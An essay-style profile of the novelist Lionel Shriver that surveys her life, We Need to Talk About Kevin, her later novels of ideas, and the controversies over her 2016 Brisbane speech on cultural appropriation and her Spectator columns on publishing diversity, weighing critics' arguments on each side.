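# Lionel Shriver: novels, essays and Spectator columns, including those on AI and authorship

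## Who is Lionel Shriver, and how did We Need to Talk About Kevin make the name?

Lionel Shriver (born 1957) is an American novelist and journalist best known for *We Need to Talk About Kevin* (2003), in which the mother of a teenage mass murderer looks back on her son's upbringing. In 2005 the novel won the Orange Prize, a British prize for novels in English by women, now called the Women's Prize for Fiction. Shriver has written a column for the Spectator, a right-leaning British weekly, since 2017. She lived in Belfast and then London for more than thirty years before moving to Portugal in October 2023.

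Many readers know only *Kevin*, and admire Shriver for putting into print what mothers seldom admit. Others came across her opinions before her novels. Critics have called her racist, transphobic and Islamophobic, and when Publishers Weekly profiled her in December 2025, typing "Is Lionel Shriver" into a search engine brought up "right wing", "conservative" and "a Trump supporter". The same profile pointed out that her 2010 novel *So Much for That* attacked America's for-profit health care, which is not a typical right-wing position. *I'm Dangerous, Me*, the critic Kevin Power's hostile essay on her collected journalism, doubts that she is really a novelist: "What she is, if she's anything, is a polemicist." *Kevin* is a fair place to start judging that charge, because hardly anyone who picked it up in 2003 had heard of Shriver or her opinions.

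### From Raleigh to Belfast

Lionel Shriver was born Margaret Ann Shriver in Gastonia, North Carolina, and grew up in Raleigh. Her father, a Presbyterian minister, joined the civil rights march from Selma to Montgomery and later became president of Union Theological Seminary in New York. Her mother was an executive in the National Council of Churches. By 12 Shriver was fighting them openly about God, and in *Talking about Kevin* she told Tara Brady of the Irish Times that she was dragged to church by the hair one Sunday. The quarrel also influenced her fiction. Asked in Three Monkeys Online's *We need to talk about Kevin* why religion plays no part in the novel, she said she finds it almost impossible to sympathise with a religious character.

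She took the name Lionel at 15. She was a tomboy who resented being born a girl, and she has said she chose a man's name deliberately. The name misled her interviewer at Three Monkeys Online, who admitted marvelling, while reading *Kevin*, at how well a man had captured a woman's voice.

Shriver studied at Barnard College and took a master's degree in fine arts at Columbia, where she found an agent and wrote a first novel that nobody bought. She sold her second, then left the United States, spent time in Kenya, Thailand and Israel, and settled in Belfast during the Troubles, the decades of political violence in Northern Ireland. Brady dates the move to 1989 and Power to 1987. 1987 is more likely, because Brady also says she arrived just before the Enniskillen bombing of November 1987. She stayed about 12 years before moving to London.

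Shriver began working as a journalist in Belfast to supplement her income from novels. She recorded three-minute editorials for BBC Radio Ulster and wrote opinion pieces on the Troubles for the Wall Street Journal. She found that she enjoyed arguing for unpopular positions and kept doing it.

### The novels nobody bought

*The Female of the Species* (1987) is about anthropology and first love, and *Checker and the Derailleurs* (1988) is about a rock drummer and immigration. *Game Control* (1994) deals with demography and epidemiology, and *A Perfectly Good Family* (1996) deals with an inheritance. In *Double Fault* (1997), a driven tennis professional marries a younger player with more natural talent, and the marriage turns hostile once his ranking overtakes hers. Shriver was building novels around large public subjects long before she had a wide readership.

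Between the second and third of those, Shriver published a Belfast novel that appeared under two titles, *The Bleeding Heart* (1990) and *Ordinary Decent Criminals* (1992), which some bibliographies list as separate books. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Bleeding Heart* describes Estrin Lancaster, a restless American in Belfast who takes up with Farrell O'Phelan, a cynical bomb-disposal man, and The Borough Press's blurb for *Ordinary Decent Criminals* describes the same couple in the same city. A bookseller's listing on AbeBooks confirms that the book first came out in New York in 1990 under the earlier title. Shriver had therefore published six novels before *Kevin*, and Power, who credits her with seven during the Belfast years, counts one too many.

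None of the six earned enough in royalties to cover its advance. Shriver called them "an object lesson in how easy it is to squander other people's money" in Publishers Weekly's *Art Imitates Life* (2007). She finished *The New Republic*, a satire about terrorism, in 1998 but could not find a publisher, and it did not appear until 2012. In Hot Press' *Author as celebrity* (2006), she said "I don't write for a desk drawer" and that she would have stopped, or at least taken a long break, if *Kevin* had failed too.

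### Letters to Franklin

The narrator of *We Need to Talk About Kevin* is Eva Khatchadourian, who built a successful company publishing travel guides and had a child in her late thirties, largely because her husband Franklin wanted one. In late 2000, she barely notices the national argument over the presidential count in Florida. Her son Kevin is in a juvenile prison for murdering seven fellow students, a cafeteria worker and a teacher on a day she calls only "Thursday". She lives alone near the prison, visits him, and writes long letters to Franklin, going back over their whole marriage.

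By Eva's account, the trouble started when Kevin was a newborn and refused her breast. He would not talk until he was three or use a toilet until he was six, though Eva is sure he could have done both earlier. Once, in a rage over the toilet training, she threw him and broke his arm. Kevin told his father it was an accident, then used the lie as leverage against her. When his little sister Celia lost an eye to drain cleaner while Kevin was minding her, Eva was certain he was responsible. Franklin saw an ordinary boy with an unfair mother, and eventually asked for a divorce.

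A reader therefore assumes Franklin is living elsewhere, probably with Celia, and not answering Eva's letters. Near the end, Eva describes the morning of that Thursday. Kevin killed his father and sister at home with a crossbow before leaving for school, so Franklin was already dead when she began writing to him.

Shriver tends to play down the letters. In her first draft Eva addressed Franklin as "you", and turning the chapters into letters took little more than adding "Dear Franklin" at the top and "Love, Eva" at the bottom. She told Three Monkeys Online that the device is "decorative" and that the story underneath is conventional and chronological. That seems too modest, because the late surprise depends on readers assuming that Franklin can read the letters. Shriver partly concedes this in the same answer, where she says the change suited her "evil manipulative purposes". The surprise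 did not work on everyone. Kirkus Reviews called the husband "not so mysteriously absent" and found the hints coy.

The letters also leave Eva as the only witness. Shriver considers her honest but unreliable: Eva tells the truth as she understands it, but she is justifying herself and selects the stories that damn Kevin. Shriver's example is a kindergarten scene in which a girl with eczema scratches her skin open and Eva portrays Kevin as a wicked tempter. Without Eva's slant, the scene contains little to blame a small boy for.

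### Did the mother make the killer?

Eva did not want the baby, disliked the child, and could not hide it. Did that help turn him into a murderer, or did she dislike him because she saw what he was before anyone else did? "No, I don't know!" Shriver replied in The Bookseller's *Lionel Shriver*, an interview for the British edition, adding that nobody gets such a verdict on their own life. She found it ironic that parenting advice puts everything down to maternal love while scientists keep finding genetic links to character, and she thought that both matter.

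Readers have also divided over whether to blame Kevin or his mother, Eva. Two sisters in a book club told Shriver that they recognised Kevin at once because they had grown up with a brother who they said was evil from the beginning. Other readers cannot stand Eva. Kirkus's reviewer thought the novel implied both that Eva was a bad mother and that Kevin was a devil child.

Power thinks the question was never open. He argues that the long inventory of Kevin's childhood only feels like a weighing of evidence, because Shriver has "kept her thumb on the scales". In his reading, the boy starts cruel and stays cruel, and the reader's thrill lies in writing him off as beyond repair. The obvious reply is that this is Eva's account of Kevin, and the eczema scene shows how far she can bend a story. Some moments also don't fit a born devil. Chris Barton, in *Lionel Shriver*, a favourable review for the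 New Zealand Herald, quotes one in which Eva finds despair beneath her son's fury: "He wasn't mad. He was sad."

Still, Power has a point that the unreliable narrator doesn't fully answer. Eva says for years that the boy is dangerous, Franklin says he is fine, and then Kevin kills eleven people, including Franklin. The plot was always going to prove Eva right about the danger, but it doesn't settle the cause. What Kevin did at 15 is no evidence of what he was at birth, or of what 15 years of being disliked did to him, and Shriver gives the reader only Eva's word on that. In the last pages Eva finally asks her son why he did it, and he answers that he is no longer sure, but she plans to take him home when he gets out.

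Shriver has no children. She began the novel in her early forties and wrote it partly to find out whether she should have any. She told Brady it would have been harder to write with "a real child looking over my shoulder".

### Thirty rejections and a prize

Shriver finished the manuscript in 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, according to The Hindu, literary agents were certain that Americans did not want to read anything so dark. Dozens of agents and publishers turned the book down, and Shriver recalled in Star Tribune's *Lionel Shriver's post-anonymous world* (2008) that they did not find the narrator "sufficiently attractive". Counterpoint, a small American press, published it in the spring of 2003. The working title had been "Cradle to Grave", and Shriver joked in a 2016 interview, The Bookseller's *Lionel Shriver*, that nobody would have been interviewing her if she had kept it.

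Reviewers disagreed about the novel. Sarah A. Smith in the Guardian thought it "misguided and discordant", and Kirkus's reviewer granted Shriver skill but complained of "general unpleasantness". Zoë Green in the Observer later called it "an elegant exploration of guilt". Readers were urging their friends to read it, and by early 2005 American sales had reached 30,000 copies, Shriver's first real commercial success. In Britain, about 30 publishers rejected it before the independent Serpent's Tail published it in March 2005.

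The novel won the £30,000 Orange Prize in June, though the bookmakers had favoured Jane Gardam's *Old Filth*. The broadcaster Jenni Murray, who chaired the judges and had already interviewed Shriver about the book on Woman's Hour, praised it for acknowledging "what many women worry about but never express". The journalist Louise Jury (2005) reported in *Talking about Shriver* that Shriver brought notes to the podium marked "potentially humiliating in retrospect". Shriver thanked the judges for their bravery, because "there are a lot of people out there who hate this book".

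Sales figures give a rough idea of how much of the novel's success came from word of mouth and how much from the prize. By January 2007 Nielsen BookScan, which tracks sales through shops, had counted 44,000 copies in the United States, not hugely more than before the award. In Britain, by Shriver's own account, the total had just passed half a million. The novel found readers in America through word of mouth, but the prize and the publicity around it put *Kevin* on the British bestseller list, where none of her earlier novels had been. It remained popular, and in a Waterstone's poll that The Bookseller reported in 2010, the public chose *Kevin* as its favourite past winner of the prize, with 26% of the vote.

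Lynne Ramsay's film, with Tilda Swinton as Eva and Ezra Miller as the teenage Kevin, competed at Cannes in May 2011 and opened in Britain that October. In *Lionel Shriver, author*, Shriver wrote that she had sold the option, talked to the team a few times and watched from a distance. In one of those conversations, Shriver, who dislikes voiceovers, talked Ramsay out of her plan to keep the letters as one.

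Without the novel's letters, Ramsay needed another way to withhold information, so she broke the story into pieces. Will Brooker (2011), in *Film review*, called the result "a disconnected experience", which viewers assemble from Eva's memories. The film loses some of the novel's uncertainty, though, because viewers see Kevin at the dinner table after his sister's injury, while readers have only Eva's word for it. The reviewer in Boston Review's *We Need to Talk About Kevin* thought Ramsay had played this scene as horror. Shriver was pleased with the film, though she told Brady that she would probably not have made all the same decisions.

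### The columns

In July 2005, a month after the prize, Shriver began a column in the Guardian. She was no longer short of money but still had the freelancer's habit of taking whatever work came. In the 2006 Hot Press interview, she described turning down a 500-word Guardian piece when she was already swamped, then agreeing to write it when the editor mentioned £250.

Shriver had written several diaries for The Spectator before its editor, Fraser Nelson, hired her as a regular columnist in September 2017, to alternate with Matthew Parris. *Tear down statues?* (Shriver, 2017), her first column, began with the Confederate monuments she had walked past as a child in Raleigh. She was still writing for the magazine in 2026.

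By then, *Kevin* had also made Shriver a commentator on mass shootings, a role she never asked for. In *Say nothing*, another early Spectator column, she explained that Sky News and the BBC would ring her for comment whenever there was a mass shooting in America. She found this embarrassing: "I'm only an expert on a school killer I made up."

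## What do the later novels argue, and do they succeed as fiction?

Most of Shriver's books since *Kevin* are novels of ideas, in which the characters argue or embody the sides of a public question. She usually changes one condition of ordinary life, such as the worth of the dollar or a city's rules on housing migrants, and follows a family through the results. She told Publishers Weekly that she likes writing books that "fill a gap" in public discussion, and that harder tasks interest her more. This is a risky way for a columnist to write fiction. Reviewing *The Motion of the Body Through Space* (2020), a satire on extreme endurance sports, Anthony Cummins wondered in the Literary Review why she bothered to build a story around her point when she already had a public platform.

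### The earlier experiments

*The Post-Birthday World* (2007) uses the method but raises hardly any public question. Irina McGovern, an American illustrator in London with a steady partner, suddenly wants to kiss a snooker player on his birthday. In alternating chapters, Shriver follows the years after Irina kisses him and the years after she doesn't. Each life has pleasures and miseries that the other lacks, so readers never find out which man she should have chosen.

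*So Much for That* (2010), a finalist for the National Book Award, is about what illness costs in America. Shep Knacker has saved for years to retire to an island off Africa. When he tells his wife, Glynis, that he has bought the tickets, she says she has mesothelioma, a cancer, and will need his health insurance. His savings fall from $731,778 to $3,492 in a year. Shep's friend Jackson makes speeches about "Mugs", who work and pay their way, and "Mooches", who live off them. In 2018 a critic in The New York Review of Books traced that division through much of Shriver's fiction and found it hard not to hear the author in Jackson. The speeches are hardly necessary, because the loss of Shep's savings already shows what illness costs.

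The same critic thought that Shriver's Mooches "smell of cardboard", and counted Edison among them. He is the jazz pianist in *Big Brother* (2013) who arrives at his sister's so obese that she doesn't recognise him. Other readers liked that book much better. *How Political Obsession Turned a Novelist Boring*, a long and damning review published in The Bulwark in April 2026, still praised *Big Brother* as a sensitive novel that does not preach.

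In *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021), a married couple who have watched a parent's long decline agree to kill themselves once they have both reached 80. They take opposite sides on Brexit, which unfolds while they wait. Shriver gives them a dozen different endings, so no single one can prove that the pact was wise or foolish. Each of her next three novels has a single outcome that she chose.

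### *The Mandibles* and the worthless dollar

*The Mandibles: A Family, 2029–2047* (2016) came out of the 2008 financial crisis, which Shriver regarded as a narrow escape from something worse. In the novel, a group of countries launches the bancor, an international currency that replaces the dollar in the world's reserves, and shuts the United States out. President Dante Alvarado responds by renouncing the national debt. Treasury bonds, which cautious people buy because a default seems unthinkable, become worthless, and the dollar and the stock market crash. Alvarado makes it treason to own bancors and confiscates private gold, down to wedding rings.

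Much of the government's debt is held as savings by people like the Mandibles. Three younger generations expect to inherit a fortune from Douglas, the patriarch, until the default wipes it out. Between 2029 and 2032 they learn to live without things they had never thought about. They nurse an incontinent relative with dementia, for instance, when nobody can buy adult diapers. One marriage ends in a murder-suicide, which Alexandra Schwartz, in a New Yorker review quoted by The Rumpus (2016), described as "an act of calculated altruism" for the good of the group. Eventually the family abandons Brooklyn for upstate New York.

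The story resumes in 2047, when the great-grandchildren are middle-aged and the federal government has become increasingly authoritarian. They set out for Nevada, which has seceded, with Nollie, Douglas's daughter and a novelist in her nineties. Nevada has a flat tax, a gold standard and little help for people who can't look after themselves.

Shriver is very good on the physical side of all this, and on the jokes. Mexico builds a fence to keep American refugees out, and Judge Judy, the television judge, sits on the Supreme Court. The problem is the dialogue. The Chicago Review of Books complained that the first 200 pages or so were full of "financial talking-head sessions", and the reviewer in The Bulwark, who found the book "gritty" and "often powerful", thought that far too many conversations were lectures on fiscal discipline. From the far left, *Novelist Lionel Shriver's The Mandibles*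 (World Socialist Web Site, 2016) allowed the book some wit but judged that it "falls far short" of the crisis it describes. Shriver has to explain some economics, because few readers know what happens when a reserve currency fails, but the diapers explain it better than the lectures do. Nevada also looks like a policy proposal, because debt and paper money ruined the old country and the refuge runs on gold. The book's minority characters also drew an accusation of racism, which Shriver answered in Brisbane.

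### *Mania* and the end of stupidity

*Mania* (2024) is set in an altered recent past rather than the future. In 2010 a bestseller called *The Calumny of I.Q.* persuades Americans that prejudice against "dumb people" is the last great civil rights cause. The Mental Parity movement insists that everyone is equally intelligent and forbids ranking people by their brains. Schools drop grades and tests, and anyone may practise medicine. In 2012 Joe Biden beats the "brain-vain" Barack Obama in a primary. Children in Semantic Sensitivity class learn to say "poorly illuminated" instead of "dim". The target is obvious, and another bestseller in the novel is called *How to Be an Anti-Smartist*, which *The Mental is Political* (2024), a review in RealClearBooks, links to the real *How to Be an Antiracist*.

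The narrator, Pearson Converse, has already escaped one set of dogmas, having rebelled as a teenager against her Jehovah's Witness upbringing and moved in with the family of Emory Ruth, who became her best friend. At first the two women laugh at Mental Parity together. Then Emory sees what it could do for her career as a television commentator and starts defending it on air. Pearson, who teaches English at a university, gets into trouble for assigning Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* and loses her job. The friendship is strained because Pearson has heard what Emory says in private. After a video of Pearson ranting against the movement goes viral, public opinion swings violently the other way, and Emory supports the backlash as smoothly as she defended Mental Parity. By 2027 there are proposals to tattoo IQ scores on people's wrists and to take the vote away from those with low ones.

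Reviewers split over the novel. Maureen Corrigan in the Washington Post called it one of Shriver's best, while Laura Miller in the New York Times found the parody "ham-fisted". Kirkus Reviews (2024) considered the idea better suited to a short story, found it unclear which tyranny Shriver feared, and pointed out that book bans and attacks on liberal arts departments were coming from the right.

That last complaint is about a real weakness. People do differ in intelligence, so Mental Parity starts from a falsehood. The joke carries over to anti-racism only for readers who already believe that anti-racism also denies plain facts. Other readers will just see a silly movement with no obvious counterpart. The friendship doesn't depend on the comparison, though. Every political movement attracts people like Emory, and the reviewer in The Bulwark, who would have left the rest to *Saturday Night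 Live*, thought her a good villain. Publishers Weekly also praised *Mania* as a "cogent tale of a toxic friendship". Pearson has faults too. She chose the sperm donor for her two elder children by his IQ, and her youngest bores her. Shriver was right to give the case against Mental Parity to someone with so much of the snobbery the movement condemns.

### *A Better Life* and the spare bedroom

In 2023 Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, proposed paying residents to house asylum seekers in their homes, but the city never did it. Shriver had heard him on television, and she told Douglas Murray in a City Journal interview that she was keener to write about the plan because it never happened. In *A Better Life* (2026) the scheme goes ahead as "Big Apple, Big Heart" and, according to Publishers Weekly (2025), pays hosts $110 a day.

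Gloria Bonaventura, a divorced 62-year-old and committed progressive with a large Queen Anne house in Brooklyn, signs up to host a migrant. Her son Nico, 26, has spent the four years since he graduated from Fordham in her basement, watching YouTube and avoiding ambition. He must move upstairs to make room for the guest, and he opposes the idea. City officials grill Gloria about mould, wiring and the size of her windows, but nobody checks the stranger moving in. The scene captures Shriver's complaint about immigration policy, and it works as comedy because no one stops to explain it.

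The guest is Martine Salgado, a cheerful Honduran who says she is fleeing an abusive husband and a gang. She cooks and cleans, making Nico look even lazier than he is. Then she reveals that she has three children in Honduras and that kidnappers want $30,000 for them, and Gloria raids her retirement savings. Domingo, whom Martine introduces as her brother, moves in, though the two don't behave like siblings. His "business associate" Alonso comes next, and then four tattooed men, who take over the house. When Gloria finally calls the police, the men produce fake leases and the officers can do nothing. Gloria dies of a gunshot to the face. Martine says she was trying to stop one of the men from raping Gloria when the gun went off, but a later twist gives Martine a financial motive for murder.

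### Is Nico always right?

Kirkus Reviews (2025) called the novel Shriver's "worst book, by a wide margin" and accused her of warming to the Great Replacement, the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. It also dismissed the novel as a rehash of *The Camp of the Saints*, Jean Raspail's 1973 novel about a migrant fleet landing in France. The American Mind's *A Better Novel, a Sharper Satire*, a favourable review from the right, made the same comparison as a compliment. Library Journal gave the novel a starred review, according to RealClearBooks' *Lionel Shriver Infuriates the Literary World* (2026). Italia (2026), in *Podcast #324*, found it hilarious and never preachy.

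Politics explains much of this disagreement, but some of Shriver's natural allies noticed the lecturing too. In *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review for the Spectator, where Shriver is a columnist, Brian Martin (2026) wrote that the plot and characters can seem like "ciphers for her polemical views", although he thought the characters became believable in the end. Christopher Scalia admired the novel in *Guests of the Nation*, his Washington Free Beacon review, but said it was weakest wherever Shriver reminds readers that the house stands for the United States. She does this quite often, and one chapter ends by comparing the Bonaventuras to a French family with Nazis billeted on them.

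The damage is clearest in an argument between Nico and Martine over drinks. She tells him that he is merely lucky to have been born American. He concedes the point and says "I want to stay lucky", which is selfish, honest and very like him. The narrator then makes the case that Nico is too drunk to make, arguing that good countries are the work of many disciplined generations and that migrants whose forebears did none of that work are guilty of "a kind of cheating, mooching, or theft". Nico lives in his mother's house on his grandfather's money, so this could have been the funniest passage in the book if Shriver had left him to say it himself. But when Murray raised the scene, Shriver set out the argument with no sign of irony.

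That makes one of her defences harder to accept. When Publishers Weekly asked about language in the novel that would suit a white nationalist rally, she replied that centrist Americans also say "invasion" behind closed doors, and that characters "do not necessarily represent the author's point of view". Both points are fair in general, but she described Alonso to Murray as a way to "express a much savvier version" of what migrants feel. Alonso despises Americans for letting him in, and tells Nico that if foreigners tried to take Honduras, "we punch you in your face!" Shriver's editor wanted to cut him, supposedly because he was irrelevant, but Shriver suspected that his opinions made the editor nervous. Shriver was right to keep him. He is a crook who loves English and likes people to correct his mistakes, which makes him livelier than most mouthpieces.

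She has better arguments than the one about characters. In spiked's *Sympathy is always for the migrant*, she said that the novel's title raises the question "'a better life' for whom", since novels about immigration nearly always follow the immigrant and leave the host population as background. That gap is real, and a novelist is entitled to fill it. She also insisted that the book criticises the hosts. None of Gloria's three grown children has a child, so the family will die out and leave the house to nobody, and Shriver, who has no children either, called this a self-criticism. The book also mocks Nico a good deal, and Scalia thought him nearly as much a target as the policies he hates. He resembles Liam, the 31-year-old who won't leave his parents' home in "Domestic Terrorism", a story in her 2018 collection *Property*. But readers see Liam through his exasperated mother, and here they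 see everything through Nico. Shriver said she was surprised by how much she sympathised with him, and her sympathy shows in the full inner life she gives him, which no other Mooch in her fiction gets.

Martine gets much less. The Atlantic's reviewer, quoted in Briefly's *The Fine Balance Required of an 'Authorial Rant'*, complained of "sociology, not psychology". Shriver answers that the book deliberately leaves open whether Martine is a paragon or a very clever fraud, just as people can use the same facts to argue for or against mass immigration. Reviewers disagree about whether the ending settles the question. A critic in City Journal remained "radically uncertain" about Martine even at the climax, and Scalia thought Nico's theories about her unproven, but The Bulwark's reviewer found little ambiguity left by the final scene.

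Even if Scalia is right that Martine may be innocent, Gloria is still dead, and she would be alive if she had listened to her son. Events in *Kevin* prove Eva right about her son too, but they leave open the novel's central question of what made him a killer. In *A Better Life* readers may go on wondering about Martine, but the plot leaves only one possible answer to the public question of whether Gloria should have opened her door. Shriver told Bloomberg's Mishal Husain that the takeover of the house is a metaphor for undocumented immigration under President Biden. The story works as a thriller about one unlucky household, and even The Bulwark's reviewer found parts of it compelling. But it is badly slanted as a picture of a country, because nearly every migrant who comes through Gloria's door is a criminal and the only possible exception is Martine.

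## What did Shriver argue in Brisbane and in the Spectator, and what did critics answer?

On 8 September 2016 Shriver gave the opening address at the Brisbane Writers Festival, a 45-minute attack on the idea of cultural appropriation. People use the term, usually as a criticism, when an outsider takes up a group's culture, voice or experience. In *Creativity in an Age of Constraint*, a lecture to an Australian think tank three years later, Shriver (2019) recalled worrying only that her point was too obvious and would bore people. Within days of the Brisbane address, newspapers in Australia, Britain and America were publishing arguments about it.

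### Other people's hats

Shriver began with Bowdoin, an American college where students had got into trouble over miniature sombreros at a tequila party. Kenan Malik (2016), in *Who Is Appropriating What?*, quotes her moral that "you're not supposed to try on other people's hats", although novelists are paid to do that. Power objects that she relied on biased sources, and that later reporting pointed to a pattern of racist behaviour among white students there. He is right that Bowdoin was a poor example. Her evidence from fiction was thin too, and she later admitted that in 2016 she was "hard-pressed" to find any. Her main example was Chris Cleave, a white British novelist whom reviewers had criticised for writing as a Nigerian girl.

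Shriver's argument doesn't depend on Bowdoin. She took her definition from Susan Scafidi, a law professor at Fordham University, who describes cultural appropriation as taking another culture's intellectual property, traditional knowledge, expressions or artefacts without permission. Shriver asked how a novelist would get permission, and imagined standing on a street corner with a clipboard, collecting signatures for the right to put an Indonesian in chapter twelve. It's a good joke about a real difficulty. Somebody can sometimes grant or refuse permission to use the religious symbols and intellectual property that Scafidi's definition also covers, but nobody can give permission on behalf of all Indonesians.

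Shriver went on to say that fiction consists of taking things that belong to other people. She called the novelist, who puts words into strangers' mouths, "the premier pickpocket of the arts". Dalton Trumbo wrote *Johnny Got His Gun* about a soldier who lost his limbs and face in the First World War, though Trumbo had no such injuries himself. She argued that if authors could write only about people like themselves, only memoir would be left.

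She also attacked the idea of identity behind the complaint. She said that "being Asian is not an identity," and that being gay or disabled isn't one either. She mentioned a well-meaning novel she had reviewed, whose Chinese immigrant characters had, in her view, few traits besides being Chinese. She put on a sombrero at the end, by her account for the last three words, though journalists reported that she wore it throughout.

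### Luella on a leash

Shriver also used the speech to answer reviewers' charge that *The Mandibles*, her novel about an American default, was racist. The charge rests mainly on Luella, the black second wife of the family's rich white patriarch. Luella has dementia, and her relatives tie her to a chair and walk her on a leash. Ken Kalfus, who reviewed the book for the Washington Post and called it "right-wing" on his own website, objected to this. *Lionel Shriver's 'Mandibles' Creates Discord for the Wrong Reasons* (Chicago Review of Books, 2016) also called the treatment of Luella degrading.

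Shriver replied that identity politics requires novelists to handle black characters "with kid gloves" and keep them out of any scene that might look disrespectful out of context. In context the leash makes some sense, because a family in a collapsing city might well restrain someone who no longer knows where she is. The World Socialist Web Site reviewer added that Shriver is unkind to all her characters, whatever their race. However, Shriver put only one of them on a leash, and she chose that character's race and illness too, although the image of white Americans leading a black woman that way has a history.

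Shriver's reply doesn't answer the complaint that Selma, the other black character who bothered the Chicago reviewer, is a stock figure. Selma appears for a few pages and says things like "I don't see why the gubment ever pay anything back". A week after the speech, Shriver herself told TIME that a writer who makes a minority character only a representative of the group has done the job badly. Luella's scenes can be defended by that standard, but Selma's are much harder to defend.

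### The walk-out and the festival

Yassmin Abdel-Magied, a Sudanese-Australian engineer and memoirist, walked out about 20 minutes into the speech. She explained why in a blog post, which the Guardian republished. The festival then organised a "Right of Reply" session for the Saturday with Abdel-Magied, the novelist Rajith Savanadasa and the journalist Suki Kim, who had less than three hours' notice. Shriver couldn't attend because she was across the hall talking about *The Mandibles*. Malik thinks the organisers chose the time deliberately.

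The organisers also distanced themselves from her speech. AWP's *Lionel Shriver Responds to Outcry Following her Keynote* (2016) quotes the festival's director, Julie Beveridge, telling the New York Times that Shriver "did not speak to her brief", which was "community and belonging". Shriver says that she turned that theme down when the organisers proposed it, that they welcomed identity politics instead, and that her publisher later sent them the emails to prove it. The programme still listed the old theme. If the emails support her account, the festival treated her badly.

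The organisers probably didn't censor her, though. Malik accused them of removing links to the speech from their website. Kim, who was in the audience, denies this in The New Republic's *What Happened in Brisbane*, writing that the site never had links to the text and that Beveridge told people she didn't have a copy. Shriver delivered the whole speech, and the Guardian printed it.

### Who may write, and who gets paid

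Abdel-Magied's most quoted line, that Shriver's attitude "drips of racial supremacy", is her least useful, because nothing in Shriver's speech treats anyone as less than human. Her argument about publishing is much better. She said that a white man's novel about a Nigerian woman is not always acceptable when "the actual Nigerian woman can't get published or reviewed to begin with". The outsider earns money from an experience that the people who lived it never get the chance to sell. According to BuzzFeed, she said at the Saturday session that it would be "cool" for everyone to write any character they like once everyone has the chance to, so she was not proposing a ban.

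Kim had lived undercover in North Korea to write an investigative book, but it came out with "memoir" on the cover, while the recognised authorities on the country were white journalists. She blamed her skin colour and her sex. Kim agreed that an outsider can create an Asian character with freedom and empathy, but said that a writer may also end up "doing yellow face". She thought Shriver was wrong about identity, since a black man in America can't decide to stop being black. Shriver told TIME that group identity is a prison and that she wants everyone to get out, but people can't leave a category that others keep putting them in.

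Much of the quarrel was beside the point, because few of Shriver's serious critics denied the right she was defending, to write about other people's experience. Nesrine Malik, who criticised both women in the Guardian, called a demand that writers avoid it "a death sentence". In her 2019 lecture Shriver cited a headline saying that she shouldn't write minority characters, and said she had chosen not to read the article. She took the headline as an order, but the line that ran with it gave the Brisbane speech's lack of nuance as the reason, which is a judgement on her competence. Douglas Murray quoted that line when defending her in the Spectator.

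Her interviewer at TIME suggested that when novelists write about people unlike themselves, the dangerous caricature is the one nobody notices. Shriver said she didn't believe in "secretly bad fiction", which is hard to accept, since plenty of readers once took the contented slaves in *Gone with the Wind* for history. But she also answered that novelists need permission to write bad fiction, or they will never attempt such characters. This is a strong point, because a rule allowing only perfect portraits would stop most writers.

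Shriver also answered Abdel-Magied's argument about money. Publishing is "not a zero-sum game", she said, and nothing stops people from telling their own stories. She is right that silencing white authors wouldn't help. If Cleave had dropped his Nigerian girl, he would presumably have written about somebody else, and no Nigerian novelist would have got his place on the list. But Shriver's own experience casts doubt on the claim that nothing stops people, since *Kevin* was rejected some 30 times in Britain before it was published. If the problem is whom publishers take on, the remedy is for them to look harder, as Penguin Random House announced in 2017 that it would.

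### Penguin's questionnaire

The company wanted its new staff and the books it acquired to reflect British society by 2025 in ethnicity, gender, sexuality, disability and social mobility. After a colleague forwarded her an email about the plan, Shriver (2018) attacked it in her Spectator column of 9 June, *When diversity means uniformity*. She mocked the questionnaire for authors, which listed "Bi" and "Bisexual" as separate answers. She also made the good point that an office full of Greeks, Russians, Argentines and South African Jews would all have to tick "White: Other", so the office would have no ethnic diversity by the company's measure.

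She then claimed that literary excellence would now come second to ticking boxes. She said one could "safely infer" that the company would publish any manuscript, however incoherent, by "a gay transgender Caribbean who dropped out of school at seven" and rode a mobility scooter. Nothing in the email supported that inference. She stood by the line when challenged on Radio 4, in an exchange The Spectator printed, and said it mocked the box-ticking.

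Tom Weldon, the head of Penguin Random House UK, replied that the goal was "an ambition, not a quota", and that the company published "on talent first and foremost". He added that a wider range of authors would reach new readers, which was good business. Twelve writers from WriteNow, the company's mentoring scheme for under-represented authors, wrote an open letter. According to their figures, reported by The Bookseller, the scheme had taken 23 people from more than 3,700 applicants over two years, about 0.6%, which made it harder to get into than Oxford. They also reminded Shriver that she had won a prize closed to men, and said nobody thought this had lowered its standards.

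That last point weakens her case, but the letter also asked whether Shriver believed "diverse writers" couldn't write good books, and she had not said so. In *A reply to my critics* (The Spectator, 2018), she pointed out that the column never mentioned WriteNow and said she supported a similar scheme at her own publisher. She objected to quotas, and argued that a company has them if it wants to match the census by a certain date, whatever it calls them. She said American affirmative action had shown the results, and gave the example of Harvard, where Asian applicants had complained of low marks for "personality".

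Malik (2018), in *What Don't We Talk of in Talking of Diversity?*, thought each side had misrepresented the other, and that Penguin Random House was not demanding quotas. He's right that the target wasn't a quota, because it wasn't binding. But Shriver's worry still applies, because editors who know the target and the date have a reason to count, and counting can affect whom they choose. Whether this made the books worse is a separate question, and she offered no example of a bad book published as a result.

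Shriver lost one job over the row when Mslexia, a British magazine for women writers, dropped her as a judge of its £5,000 short story competition. Its founder, Debbie Taylor, said Shriver's comments "alienate the very women we are trying to support". Malik mocked this as open debate "but only with the right views". In *Assaults on free speech are led by the left*, published in the Times, Aaronovitch (2018) described her arguments as the usual concerns about positive discrimination, expressed vividly. A magazine can choose its judges, and some entrants might have doubted that Shriver would read them fairly. But nobody had shown that she judged stories by who wrote them, which was the practice she was complaining about.

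### Who owns a country?

In 2016 Malik had found a more serious problem in an earlier review by Shriver of novels about immigration. In it, Shriver compared feelings about illegal immigration to those of a householder when "total strangers burst through his front door without knocking" and settle in the guest room. She also wrote that mass immigration can feel like military occupation and makes westerners feel like foreigners at home. Ten years later she built *A Better Life* around much the same picture of strangers in the house.

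Malik argued that this was Abdel-Magied's idea in reverse, because both women assume that a culture belongs to certain people, who may keep others out. Shriver's 2019 lecture sharpens the contradiction, because in it she denies that anyone owns a culture or that it has borders anyone can police. She could reply that borrowing a hat doesn't deprive its owner of it, whereas new arrivals need houses and school places. That would reconcile the lecture with complaints about housing, but not with complaints about feeling like a foreigner, which are about culture.

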